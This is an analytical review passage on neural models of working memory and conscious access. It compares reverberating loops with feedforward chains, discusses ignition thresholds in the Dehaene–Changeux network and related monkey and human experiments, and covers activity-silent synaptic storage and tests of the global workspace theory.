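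Suppose a brief pulse puts activity of 1 into the first of 20 stages, each with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. As the first stage decays, the second rises, then the third, and the peak moves one stage every 20 milliseconds. Each stage gains what the previous one loses, so the total over all stages stays constant until the signal begins to leave at the far end. A receiver that adds all the stages gets a steady signal until then, though no single stage holds it for long.

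| Share of the signal left after | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms | 600 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exciting unit, $w = 0.95$ | 61% | 47% | 37% | 22% |
| Chain of 20 stages | over 99% | 88% | 47% | 2% |

The chain holds the signal better than the loop at first, then loses it quickly. It holds the signal for roughly the number of stages times the time constant of one stage, so holding it twice as long takes twice as many stages, whereas a loop needs only a stronger connection. A receiver would also have to connect to more than one stage of the chain to get a sustained signal, because a single stage would give it only a short burst at one particular moment.

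Sources differ on how well chains tolerate errors in connection strength. Goldman's 2007 paper describes their robustness as similar to that of linear recurrent networks, while Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, call chains more robust. The example suggests how both can be right. If every link is 5 per cent too weak, the total fades with a time constant of 400 milliseconds, as in the loop with $w = 0.95$. If every link is 5 per cent too strong, the total grows to only about 1.8 times its original size before the signal leaves the chain, whereas activity in a loop with $w = 1.05$ would keep growing.

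A network can work as a chain even if its neurons have connections in both directions, because the stages can be patterns of activity across many neurons instead of separate groups. In the balanced circuit, for example, the first stage is the difference between the two populations' activity and the second is their sum. This complicates the test of cutting the loops, because cutting connections in such a network might destroy the memory even though no pattern of activity had been sustaining itself.

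Recordings also may not show whether a loop or a chain produces the activity. Qian and colleagues simulated a self-exciting network and a chain, recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each, and fitted a standard type of model to the recordings. The fits reproduced the recorded activity very well but made both networks look self-exciting. They conclude that researchers need to disturb the activity directly to find out which mechanism produces it. The late firing in monkeys might therefore come from a chain rather than a loop.

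### What noise does to each circuit

So far the circuits have been free of noise, which affects loops and chains differently. Suppose a linear loop retains a fraction $a$ of its activity from one time step to the next, and new noise enters at every step. After $k$ steps the signal has shrunk to $a^k$ of its original size, while the loop has accumulated the noise of all earlier steps. The ratio of signal power to noise power, relative to the input's own ratio, is

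$$a^{2k}(1 - a^2).$$

This sums to exactly 1 over all $k$, whatever the value of $a$, so a stronger loop makes the trace last longer only by making it weaker at the start. The first value is 0.36 for $a = 0.8$ and about 0.10 for $a = 0.95$.

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, proved a general version of this. For a large class of linear networks, including all those with symmetric connections, the total is 1 no matter how many neurons they have. For any linear network of $N$ neurons, the total can't exceed $N$. Reaching that limit takes a chain, possibly a hidden one, that amplifies the signal as it passes along, lifting it above the noise that later stages add.

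Real neurons cannot fire arbitrarily fast, so amplifying chains soon reach a limit. Ganguli and colleagues found that this lowers the maximum to the square root of $N$, which a chain can reach by spreading the signal over more neurons at each successive stage. In his slides *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, Ganguli gives an example with 135 layers and about 9,000 neurons. If each neuron holds a signal for 10 milliseconds, the chain holds a sequence of inputs for 1.35 seconds.

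Energy is another constraint. Ritter and Chadwick (2026), in a preprint on working memory, calculate that the energy a chain needs rises exponentially with the number of neurons if it is to make full use of them against noise. Self-exciting networks use little energy but lose information quickly. When Ritter and Chadwick let an optimisation procedure choose the connections, it produced a third design, which passed the signal along a sequence of rotating patterns. These networks resisted noise better than chains and used less energy than self-exciting networks.

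The bistable unit avoids the build-up of noise differently. After a small disturbance, its rate returns to 1 within a few tens of milliseconds, so successive disturbances do not add up. A disturbance erases the content only if it pushes the unit across its threshold. Nonlinear responses can help chains too. *Nearly extensive sequential memory lifetime achieved by coupled nonlinear neurons* (2012) reports memory lifetimes that grow almost in proportion to the number of neurons. Ignition in the spiking network is closer to a switch than to a graded loop, so the poor performance of linear loops under noise is not a strong argument against reverberation as a way to hold a single content.

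## Amplifying weak inputs and setting a threshold

Writers on the workspace use the word "amplification" for three different effects. A graded gain makes every response larger, while a stronger stimulus still produces a stronger response. Attention strengthens the response to one stimulus because the person is looking for it or needs it for a task. In ignition, activity reinforces itself until its strength depends little on the stimulus. All three can help a faint stimulus, but only ignition separates stimuli that take over the workspace from those that fade.

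### Vigilance, attention and ignition

The spiking simulations show a graded effect and ignition, but not attention. To study the graded effect, Dehaene and Changeux gave an isolated column half-second pulses of varying strength while varying the vigilance current. Firing rose smoothly with both. The two effects mostly added, so vigilance was not strictly a gain, which would multiply the response.

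Very weak pulses were an exception. They produced no spikes when the vigilance current was close to zero, but some when it was between −1.0 and −1.5. A single neuron with no loops behaved in much the same way, so the vigilance current can make a weak input produce spikes without reverberation.

The vigilance current reaches all neurons alike, so unlike attention, it cannot favour one stimulus over another. The closest these models come to attention is in the 1998 Stroop network, where the workspace amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units. Even then, the response still varied with the input.

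Ignition is the effect that depends on the long loops, as the simulation with disabled top-down connections showed.

### The shortest stimulus that ignites the network

Dehaene and Changeux measured how long a stimulus had to last to ignite the full network at different levels of vigilance. At a current of −1.0, 5 milliseconds could be enough. The minimum was 15 milliseconds at −0.8 and about 30 at −0.6. They describe the change from 5 to 15 as a lowering of the threshold, but by their numbers it rose. Varying the strength of the stimulus instead of its duration gave similar results.

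When vigilance was lower still, no stimulus, however long or intense, could ignite the network, and activity stayed in the thalamus and the first cortical stages of area A.

Changing vigilance from −0.6 to −1.0 makes an isolated column respond somewhat more strongly to a stimulus, but in the full network it cuts the required stimulus duration to about a sixth. The network's loops compound the effect of vigilance each time activity passes through them.

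Dehaene and Changeux conclude that processing beyond the first stages requires a minimum of spontaneous activity or "wakefulness". Their results support the need for wakefulness better than the need for spontaneous activity. At −0.6 the network had no ongoing spikes and no rhythm of 40 cycles a second, yet a long enough stimulus still ignited it. Ignition requires neurons that are excitable enough, whether or not they are already active. Dehaene and Changeux tentatively compare this quiet but responsive condition to the minimally conscious state, in which patients with severe brain injuries show fluctuating signs of perceiving their surroundings.

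Dehaene and Changeux also suggest using the perceptual threshold for brief stimuli to measure the workspace's condition. People with schizophrenia, for example, process unseen stimuli normally but have a raised threshold for seeing masked ones. Dehaene and Changeux predict that nicotine, which mimics one of the brain's vigilance systems, would bring this threshold partly back to normal. In the simulation, either low vigilance or weak top-down connections can raise the threshold, so a raised threshold alone would not be enough to identify the cause.

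### The same stimulus a hundred times

To see what happens at the threshold, Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times at a vigilance current of −0.9. They measured firing in area A between 75 and 225 milliseconds after the stimulus, the period of the second peak. The distribution was bimodal, with intense and prolonged firing in one group of trials and little or none in the other. If the loops had only amplified the response by a variable amount, the trials should have clustered around one average.

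Dehaene and Changeux then compared trials that had more than 40 spikes per second in this period to trials that had fewer than 15. They looked at the local field potential, an electrical signal that sums the activity of many neurons. The responses in the two groups were almost identical until about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, then diverged sharply.

In this deterministic simulation, the exact state of every neuron before the stimulus fixes the outcome. An experimenter with electrodes would see only summary measures, and Dehaene and Changeux tested whether any of these predicted ignition. Only the phase of the ongoing oscillations in area A did, with ignition more likely if the first spikes arrived when the neurons' voltage was already high. Average firing rate, average field potential and oscillation amplitude did not predict ignition. The phase effect makes sense mechanically, but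 the statistical evidence is thin because the reported p value is just under 0.045 and they tested at least four measures.

### What a threshold adds to a gain, and what it costs

A gain preserves the order of its inputs, so later processing can still determine how much weight the amplified response gets. A threshold fixes that weight earlier, so two nearly equal stimuli have very different effects if one falls just below it and the other just above.

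A shared threshold lets all parts of the network act on the same decision. If the brain areas for speech and for hand movements each received a graded signal and applied their own cut-off, a person shown a borderline stimulus might reach for an object while sincerely denying having seen it. Dehaene and Changeux place the threshold in the network of association areas as a whole, so these areas ignite together or not at all. This joint response distinguishes ignition from amplification more than the extra signal strength does.

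Applying a threshold loses information. Suppose someone has to say whether a faint object is present, and it is present half the time. Each glimpse gives a value that is on average 1 higher if the object is there, with random noise of standard deviation 1. With the best cut-off, one glimpse gives the right answer 69 per cent of the time. Averaging the values from three glimpses raises this to 81 per cent, but if only a yes or no is kept from each glimpse, a majority vote of the three is right 77 per cent of the time. If the cut-off is high enough to keep false alarms down to 7 per cent, a single glimpse misses the object 69 per cent of the time when it is present.

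A stimulus that fails to ignite the workspace may still leave usable information elsewhere in the brain. Wu, Podvalny and colleagues (2024), in *Network mechanisms of ongoing brain activity’s influence on conscious visual perception*, showed 25 people very faint pictures of faces, animals, houses and manufactured objects. The participants had to name the category, guessing if necessary, and say whether they had recognised anything. They recognised about half the pictures and named the right category for 79 per cent of those, compared with 32 per cent of the pictures they had not recognised. Chance was 25 per cent, so a little information had survived without recognition.

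### Where faint stimuli get lost in monkeys

The simulations suggest that a near-threshold stimulus usually reaches the higher areas, whether or not it then ignites the workspace. *The threshold for conscious report* (van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues, 2018) tested where such stimuli actually fail.

The researchers trained monkeys to look at a fixed point. On half the trials, a faint circle appeared for 50 milliseconds in a place where the recorded neurons would respond to it. After a 450-millisecond delay, the monkey reported the circle by moving its eyes to where it had been, or reported its absence by looking at a small grey dot. Electrodes measured the combined firing of groups of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the later visual area V4, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The monkeys detected circles that were easy to see more than 80 per cent of the time and difficult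 ones less than 40 per cent. They also reported a circle on about 5 to 10 per cent of the trials without one.

Van Vugt and colleagues compared trials in which the monkey detected a circle with trials in which it missed one of the same contrast. They calculated how much of the activity on detected trials remained on missed trials, using the first 300 milliseconds after the circle appeared. With hard-to-see circles, 46 per cent remained in V1 and only 14 per cent in V4. With easy-to-see circles, about 80 per cent remained in both visual areas, but only 22 per cent in the prefrontal cortex. When the monkey missed a circle, the signal thus tended to be lost within the visual areas if the circle was very faint, and after them if it was stronger.

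A missed easy circle produced at least as much activity in V1 and V4 as a detected difficult one, so the amount of activity in these visual areas cannot determine whether the monkey reports a circle. In the prefrontal cortex, detected circles produced more activity than missed ones at every contrast.

The 300-millisecond period is long enough for signals to return from higher areas, which could explain some of the difference in V1. To track signals travelling up from V1 more directly, van Vugt and colleagues stimulated V1 with five brief electrical pulses, which could make the monkeys see a spot of light, and measured V4 over only 150 milliseconds. With a weak current, V4 activity on missed trials was 16 per cent of its level on detected trials. With a strong current, it was 83 per cent. Some of the signal must therefore be lost after V1, and with weak currents much of that loss occurs by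 V4.

During ignition, loops between higher areas can amplify a weak signal only if it reaches them. In the monkeys, many of the faintest signals were nearly gone before they reached the frontal cortex. A system that has to detect very faint inputs therefore also needs a reliable path to its higher areas.

Van Vugt and colleagues reproduced their results with a model of five connected areas, each represented by a single fluctuating variable. Strong mutual connections between the parietal and frontal areas let activity sustain itself once it passed a threshold. Random fluctuations sometimes crossed the threshold without a stimulus, which could explain false alarms. Dehaene, a co-author, built the model to account for the recordings, so its success shows that ignition can explain them but doesn't rule out other explanations.

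The recordings have another weakness as evidence for an all-or-none process. The monkeys had only two possible answers, and the prefrontal neurons were a type that helps plan eye movements. Their activity would probably differ sharply between the two answers even if the monkeys' perception varied gradually. Van Vugt and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate conscious experience from the ability to report it, although they cite other work in which prefrontal neurons represented the perceived stimulus without any report.

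They also tested whether they could predict the outcome before the circle appeared. No single measure predicted it well, but a combination of pupil size, brain rhythms, neural firing and the time the monkey took to start a trial did so with close to 60 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent. Higher firing beforehand made the monkeys more likely to report a circle whether or not there was one, while more efficient transmission to higher areas made them better at telling whether one was there. The simulation combines both influences in a single number, vigilance.

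The human results of Wu and colleagues are harder to explain with that single number. They scanned participants' brains in the two seconds before each picture. Participants recognised more pictures when the thalamus and the anterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, were more active. When visual areas were more active, they recognised fewer pictures and also had fewer false alarms on scrambled ones. A current that excites every area equally cannot have opposite effects in different places. The scanner was also far too slow to detect the phase of a 40-cycle-per-second rhythm, so the study could not test the one predictor found in the simulation.

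### Which connections ignition needs

In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) simulated 40 areas of the macaque cortex, ten times as many as in the spiking network, with connection strengths based on anatomical measurements. Each area had two groups of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. This is a more realistic test of the workspace hypothesis, but not an independent one, because Dehaene and Sergent co-wrote the paper.

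As in the monkey experiment, the stimulus lasted 50 milliseconds. It entered at V1, where activity grew roughly in proportion to the stimulus's strength and soon returned to its starting level. After about 200 milliseconds, area 9/46d of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex either reached a high firing rate that did not depend on the stimulus's strength or fell back. Klatzmann and colleagues counted a trial as a detection if firing in 9/46d stayed above 15 spikes per second. A stronger stimulus increased the proportion of trials with a detection.

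About 17 areas, mostly frontal and parietal, showed the same two-way split as area 9/46d because of how the measured connections link them. This result is more informative than the split in area 9/46d itself, which the model's settings were chosen to produce.

To find out which connections this requires, Klatzmann and colleagues varied the receptors and target cells of the long-distance connections. With some settings no area sustained its activity, and with others the entire cortex did. For only the association areas to sustain activity, bottom-up connections had to excite mainly excitatory neurons, through fast AMPA receptors. Top-down connections also had to reach both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with a larger share of slow NMDA receptors. Much the same settings were necessary for activity to reach the frontal cortex in a realistic 130 to 200 milliseconds.

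The short connections within each area also mattered. When NMDA receptors provided 80 per cent of local excitation, the frontal and parietal areas sustained firing at about 40 spikes per second. At 20 per cent, the rate was an implausible 173. At 100 per cent, the areas no longer had two stable states, so some fast excitation seems to help start the sustained firing.

The spiking network, by contrast, has no slow receptors within a column. Klatzmann and colleagues also analysed a single area with one excitatory population, one inhibitory population and slow local excitation, and it too jumped between a low and a high state. This kind of jump can therefore happen without loops between distant areas. In the larger model, long connections carry the stimulus to the association areas and allow many of them to jump together. The search varied what those connections act on. Removing the top-down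 connections would test more directly whether the larger model's jump depends on long loops.

In the spiking network, top-down connections strengthen sensory activity. In the 40-area model, they inhibit lower areas overall, and V1 goes quiet soon after the stimulus ends even when the frontal cortex ignites. The monkeys' results were between those of the two models, with a small increase in late V1 and V4 activity for detected circles. A network can therefore ignite without top-down connections strengthening its sensory activity.

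Klatzmann and colleagues could check one of the model's predictions against anatomy. Only in the version with realistic ignition did the share of NMDA receptors fall from sensory areas to association areas, with a correlation of −0.71 between this share and an area's rank. Measurements from 109 regions of the macaque cortex showed a correlation of −0.81. This is better support than a match to recordings that the model was built to reproduce, although a brain could have such a gradient for other reasons. The model still ignited when the researchers adjusted it to fit the measured receptor densities.

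### Is access graded after all?

As a stimulus gets stronger, people detect it more often, and the detection rate follows a smooth S-shaped curve. Dehaene and Changeux suggest that ignition may explain this shape, but signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, predicts the same shape from a graded process, without any jump in brain activity. It assumes that a stimulus produces a signal of variable strength and that the person says yes if the signal exceeds a chosen cut-off. Researchers have to look at how individual trials vary to tell the two explanations apart.

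Noel, Faivre and colleagues (2019), in *Multisensory perceptual awareness*, accept that access may be all-or-none but object that experience can have intermediate degrees. They built small networks with one unit for hearing, one for vision and one that combined the two. Following theories that link consciousness to feedback, they varied whether the combining unit sent signals back to both sensory units, one or neither.

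They calculated a simulated reaction time from the total activity of the combining unit. For a sound and a flash together, it averaged 256 milliseconds without feedback, 244 with feedback to one sensory unit and 235 with feedback to both. In another version, which kept all the feedback connections, a percept counted as conscious if activity passed certain thresholds. Reaction times were 283 milliseconds when neither percept was conscious, 229 when one was and 193 when both were.

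Noel and colleagues found a similar order in 29 people, each tested for about ten hours. A barely perceptible sound, flash or both indicated which index finger was about to feel a vibration, and this cue was usually correct. Participants pressed a key as soon as they felt the vibration, then reported what the cue had been. They reacted faster after correct cues than after misleading ones, by about 4 per cent when they had missed both parts of a double cue, 9 per cent when they had noticed one and 14 per cent when they had noticed both.

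These results show that all-or-none access to each part can produce graded behaviour, but not that access to any one part was partial. With two parts, each either accessed or not, the total can be zero, one or two. If a participant heard the sound and missed the flash, the sound may have ignited fully and the flash not at all. Participants could not report a half-seen flash because they could only answer sound, flash, both or none. The simulated times were also bound to vary continuously, because Noel and colleagues calculated them from total activity in units with smooth, S-shaped responses. They assumed, too, that a larger effect on reaction time meant a more vivid experience.

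Supporters of the workspace hypothesis can point to evidence from single trials. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021), Sergent and co-workers examined brain activity while people listened for faint sounds. As Klatzmann and colleagues describe the results, early activity varied around a single average that rose with the strength of the sound. After about 250 milliseconds, the trials split into a high-activity and a low-activity group. Sergent and co-workers attribute the split to two-way connections within the workspace, which make ignition either succeed or fail. Their experiment avoided a problem with earlier tests, which had mostly used visual stimuli whose abrupt changes might themselves have caused abrupt responses. When people did not have to report anything, activity in areas that prepare movements disappeared, but frontal and parietal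 areas still showed the split, so planning a response cannot fully explain it.

This is strong evidence that a late stage of processing is all-or-none in such tasks, but the things that pass the threshold may still differ in how clear they look or sound. Wu and colleagues told participants to answer yes even if an object seemed unclear and noisy, so a yes covered a range of experiences. A large workspace could accommodate this if an object's outline ignited and its finer details did not. The spiking network is too small to represent such a case. Visibility ratings, which researchers have collected during the attentional blink, test the question more directly because they let people give intermediate answers.

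## Keeping a representation active after the stimulus has gone

In the spiking network, the activity that follows ignition lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds and ends without any outside signal. In Dehaene and Changeux's plot for a vigilance current of −0.9, any stimulus long enough to cause ignition but shorter than 230 milliseconds produced about 230 milliseconds of activity, whether it lasted 50 milliseconds or 200. With longer stimuli, the duration of the activity again depended on how long the stimulus lasted. By then the neurons had adapted, so they could fire while the input drove them but could not keep each other active after it stopped.

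### Why the activity stops

Spike-rate adaptation ends the activity. Each spike adds to an inhibiting current, and its contribution fades with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. If a neuron fires 50 times a second for 230 milliseconds, a rough estimate from the published settings is that this current reaches about 1.5 microamperes per square centimetre near its firing threshold. This more than cancels the vigilance current of 0.9 that helped the network to ignite.

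When Dehaene and Changeux removed adaptation, the activity continued almost indefinitely. Intermediate strengths of adaptation gave intermediate durations, as in the calculation with a single adapting switch. They call the figure of 200 to 300 milliseconds only indicative because it depends on their choice of parameters. They do consider it a general result that a brief stimulus above the threshold triggers activity of roughly fixed length.

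When the activity has a fixed length, it no longer shows how long the stimulus lasted. Dehaene and Changeux compare this with an experiment Efron published in 1970, in which people judged when brief visual stimuli began and ended. The two participants whose data they reproduce were accurate for longer stimuli, but judged all stimuli below a critical length to last about 130 milliseconds. The simulation shows the same pattern, but its minimum is 100 milliseconds longer. A slowly fading response in the early visual system could also give every flash a minimum apparent duration, and Dehaene and Changeux leave open whether local factors or global loops are responsible.

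Adaptation also lets new content enter the workspace, which the first content to ignite would otherwise keep. It frees the workspace after a fraction of a second, and the neurons that have just fired are at a disadvantage because their adaptation takes time to fade. At high vigilance, with currents stronger than −1.2, the network ignites repeatedly without any stimulus and visits its representations in random order. Dehaene and Changeux predict that brain activity should likewise form a stream of separate states. They cite human scalp recordings that seem to consist of stable periods of 100 to 200 milliseconds, but note that nobody had yet related such findings to conscious reports.

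### What the extra time is for

The network has no receivers, so it cannot show how they would benefit from 230 milliseconds of activity. The longer activity could plausibly let slow receivers read the content. Suppose a receiver accumulates its input with a time constant of 100 milliseconds and responds when it reaches half of its maximum. A 40-millisecond burst brings it to only 33 per cent, while the same firing for 230 milliseconds brings it to 90 per cent. A 40-millisecond burst twice as strong would also be enough, bringing it to 66 per cent. For a single slow receiver, amplification can therefore replace some of the maintenance.

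A stronger burst is less useful if the receivers become ready at different times, because it ends before the later steps begin. A signal that lasts gives those steps a chance to use the results of earlier ones. For example, a person who sees a number and has to add three to it must still have the number in mind when the addition starts, and must then remember the sum until they can say it.

Even so, 230 milliseconds is short for many reports. Van Vugt and colleagues' monkeys had to wait 450 milliseconds before answering, and a single ignition of the length simulated in 2005 would have ended before then. It could still have started something that lasted longer, such as a plan for an eye movement or a memory of the circle's position. On this view, ignition holds a content just long enough for other systems to take it over, and something else has to maintain it over longer delays.

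### From a fraction of a second to several seconds

Dehaene (2026), in *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, a lecture at the Collège de France, describes a workspace that can seize a fleeting representation and hold it "for an arbitrary duration". People can similarly keep a telephone number in mind for as long as they rehearse it. The 2005 network cannot do this. It holds a content for a fixed fraction of a second with adaptation, and almost forever without it. To hold a content for as long as a task requires, the network would need a mechanism to control when it keeps the content and when it releases it.

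The 1998 Stroop network had a simple form of such control, because errors broke up its workspace pattern, but it lacked the adaptation that would have made the pattern fade on its own. Dehaene's description of the workspace therefore combines features of two models, neither of which has all of them.

If the brain holds a content for seconds simply by prolonging the ignition, its activity late in the delay should resemble its activity at the start. Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues, including Dehaene, tested this in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* (2017). They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head. A faint grey square appeared for 17 milliseconds at one of 20 positions on a circle, followed by masking shapes at all 20. After 2.5 to 4 seconds, participants had to say where the square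 had been, guessing if necessary. They then rated how well they had seen it, from 1 (not seen at all) to 4.

The researchers trained a computer program to tell seen from unseen trials using the MEG signal at one moment, then tested it at other moments. When they trained it on the period from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the square, it worked only weakly beyond that period and failed after about 700 milliseconds. Programs trained on other moments of the delay also tended to work only at nearby moments, so a seen square left a long series of changing patterns. Trübutschek and colleagues conclude that working memory is partly a prolonged conscious episode and partly a succession of further steps.

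This counts against one long ignition, at least for this task. A chain of stages would produce this kind of result, but the program was detecting whether participants had seen the square, and the patterns that carried its position could have behaved differently.

### Memory without firing

Experiments since the 1970s have linked working memory to neurons that keep firing during the delay after a stimulus, as *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* recounts. In 2008, Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed that neurons could also store information in their synapses and then stop firing, a mechanism called activity-silent storage.

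When a neuron fires repeatedly, calcium builds up at its synapses and raises the probability $u$ that they release transmitter. Firing also uses up transmitter, which lowers the fraction $x$ that is available. The strength of a synapse is proportional to $ux$. Because $x$ recovers faster than $u$ falls, the synapses of recently active neurons stay stronger for a while. A later signal that excites all neurons equally then has the most effect on the group that fired before, which brings the content back. If the group also reactivates by itself from time to time, it renews these changes and can preserve them for longer.

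The experiment with the grey squares also tested whether people can remember something without conscious perception or ongoing activity. The first version had 17 participants, 13 of whom provided usable MEG recordings. On half the trials, a clearly visible distracting square appeared during the delay. In the second version, 21 people also had to remember one or five digits. Participants who guessed would have chosen the exact position 5 per cent of the time.

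| | Seen squares | Unseen squares |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position reported, first version | 69% | 22% |
| Exact position reported, second version | 78% | 26% |
| Position detectable in the MEG signal | from about 120 to 800 ms, then on and off during the delay | from about 180 to 500 ms |
| Lasting drop in brain rhythms of 8 to 30 cycles a second | yes | no |

Participants still reported the exact position of 21 per cent of the unseen squares after 4 seconds, and the distracting square made no measurable difference. Remembering five digits made answers about unseen squares less precise but did not affect answers about seen squares. The memory for unseen squares is therefore not completely independent of conscious working memory.

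Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019), in *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, found that non-conscious working memory can hold more than one item. They flashed two squares in succession to 38 people. After 2.5 seconds, participants could report both the positions and the order of the squares better than chance, even when they had not seen them. If the workspace can hold only one content at a time, this memory must lie outside it.

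### Were the squares really unseen?

*Working Memory and Consciousness* (2018), a review of such experiments, objects that these experiments rely on participants' own ratings of visibility. Some people may have glimpsed a square but rated it as unseen because they were unsure. Trübutschek and colleagues anticipated this objection, and a rough calculation gives their reply some support. On about half the unseen trials, the answer was within two positions of the square, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. If mislabelled trials explained the difference, participants would have seen at least 33 of every 100 "unseen" squares and guessed correctly on another 17. About two thirds of the correct answers would then come from squares they had seen.

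Brain activity on those trials should therefore look largely like activity on seen trials. But the lasting drop in rhythms was absent even when the answer was correct. This argument is inconclusive because mislabelled squares would probably be the least visible ones, with the faintest brain responses, and the researchers had few unseen trials to analyse.

Participants may instead have guessed the position at once and then consciously remembered their guess. If so, the position they were going to choose should have been detectable during the delay. It was for seen squares, but for unseen ones it became detectable only around the time of the response. Trübutschek and colleagues acknowledge that several of these arguments depend on null results, and that recordings from inside the brain might reveal activity that MEG missed. Studies using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks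 blood flow, have suggested that the prefrontal cortex may be active while people remember unseen stimuli. The evidence that participants remembered unseen squares is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did so without sustained neural activity.

### Does silent storage need loops?

Trübutschek and colleagues showed in a simulation that synaptic storage could produce their results. Their network was a ring of neurons, each of which responded most strongly to one position and had two-way connections to the others. Changes at the synapses decayed with a time constant of 4 seconds, so nearly half of each change remained after the simulated 3-second delay.

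The result depended on the mask's strength. With a weak mask, the neurons for the square's position became active again several times during the delay, and the network recalled the position almost perfectly. With a strong mask, they stayed inactive until a general recall signal arrived, but the network still did better than chance. With noise and a mask close to the critical strength, the same network reproduced both kinds of trial, with reactivation during the delay in 2,035 of 4,000 trials.

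Silent storage still depends on loops in this simulation, because the stored changes are in the connections between the ring's neurons. Cutting these connections would erase the memory, even if no activity was circulating. But the mechanism doesn't seem to require a loop. The changes occur on the sending side of the synapse, so a neuron with only one-way connections would also transmit more strongly for a few seconds after firing.

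The case of the seen squares is closer to reverberation than the word "silent" suggests. *Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex* notes that bursts of firing can sustain themselves even with long pauses between them. Such a network still maintains its own activity, but at a slower pace. The real alternative to reverberation is activity that dies away and leaves a hidden trace, as in the simulation of unseen squares.

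A single network may be able to hold a memory either with or without continuous firing. *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory* describes a model of the monkey cortex with synapses that change temporarily. At medium dopamine levels, the model kept firing throughout the delay. At low and high levels the firing stopped, but a neutral stimulus briefly brought back activity related to the memory.

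### What the workspace theory has conceded

Dehaene and Naccache made active firing a condition for conscious access. Silent storage is consistent with that condition, because a content can be in memory without being conscious. But it contradicts the belief that working memory requires constant firing. Trübutschek and colleagues, who include one of the theory's founders, concede this and add that "even consciously perceived items may not always be 'in mind.'"

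It also suggests a way to understand the claim that the workspace can hold a content for an arbitrary duration. The content may be in the workspace only from time to time and stored silently in between. Each ignition could then be brief, as in the 2005 network, but the person could use the content for much longer. The 2005 network cannot work like this because its synapses do not change, so a content leaves no trace from which it could be reactivated.

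People use working memory to manipulate information as well as to store it. In *Probing the limits of activity-silent non-conscious working memory*, Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2019) asked participants to remember the position of a square and, on some trials, to rotate it mentally around the circle. Participants did the rotation task better than chance even when they had not seen the square. But according to *Activity silent non conscious working memory at work*, a summary by the researchers' institute, CEA-Joliot, signs of conscious processing appeared in their brain activity when the instruction to rotate arrived, on unseen trials too. Trübutschek and colleagues conclude that people can store information without consciousness or persistent activity, but need both to manipulate it.

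This experiment is the best evidence here that active maintenance allows people to chain mental steps. A hidden trace at a synapse has no effect on other neurons until something reactivates it, so it cannot serve as the input to an operation. However, the experiment tested only one operation, and its conclusion depends on how reliably the measured brain rhythms indicate consciousness. *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness* (2020) also cites several studies that conflict with the activity-silent account of storage.

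### Information that waits without access

An experiment that Sergent and co-workers published in 2013 suggests that keeping a representation is not enough for access, since the brain can retain a stimulus without the person becoming aware of it. In his 2026 lecture, Dehaene describes how they flashed a striped pattern for 50 milliseconds, so faintly that people could report its orientation on only about 80 per cent of trials. A brief cue then drew attention to where the pattern had been or to another place. When the cue marked the right place, people reported the orientation more accurately, were better at detecting the pattern, and rated it as more visible. An independent group replicated the effect, and Sergent and others later found similar effects with sounds.

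The cue contained no information about the orientation, so participants must have retained some until the cue appeared. Dehaene takes this to mean that attention can trigger conscious perception after the stimulus has gone. A more modest explanation is that the cue helped participants decide which of several weak traces to trust. Both explanations require information to persist in the brain before participants can report it confidently, but only Dehaene's requires the cue to have caused conscious access.

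The 2005 network would have difficulty reproducing this effect. Without ignition, its firing soon dies away, leaving almost nothing for a late cue to strengthen. The lower areas would need their own memory, held in continued local firing or in changed synapses. This memory could be quite short, since even the position of the unseen squares stayed detectable in the MEG signal for about half a second.

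Access to a clear stimulus can also be delayed. When people have to respond to a sound and then to a letter, they respond late to the letter if it arrives while they are still dealing with the sound. Dehaene reports that people do not notice this delay. They judge that the letter appeared at or after the end of the first task, and they leave the delay out of their estimates of how long they took to respond to it. The letter had already reached the brain and remained there in some form, since they went on to identify it. Persistence is therefore not enough for access, even when the stimulus is easy to see.

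### When a picture disappears

Supporters of the workspace theory have also had to predict what happens when a person keeps seeing the same thing. The Cogitate consortium tested the theory against integrated information theory, which places consciousness mainly in the back of the cortex (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions before seeing the results, and researchers with no stake in either collected and analysed the data. Dehaene co-authored the published plan (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*).

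The 256 participants watched clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. According to the workspace prediction, the prefrontal cortex should ignite 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared, become less active while the content stayed in silent storage, and ignite again when the picture disappeared. The second ignition would update the workspace with the new percept, an empty screen.

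This prediction reflects the idea, which came after the 2005 simulation, that the workspace is active mainly when its content changes. The prediction does not come from the simulation itself, where a stimulus longer than 230 milliseconds kept at least the lowest area firing for about as long as the stimulus lasted, and nothing in the network would respond when it disappeared.

In the most direct test, Ferrante and colleagues recorded from 655 electrodes that doctors had placed in the prefrontal cortex of 31 patients for medical reasons. They found 123 that responded when a picture appeared, but none that responded at the predicted times to both its appearance and its disappearance. An exploratory analysis found one electrode that responded to both, but each response came after only 0.15 seconds. Activity across all the prefrontal electrodes briefly distinguished faces from objects after the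 pictures appeared, but not after they disappeared.

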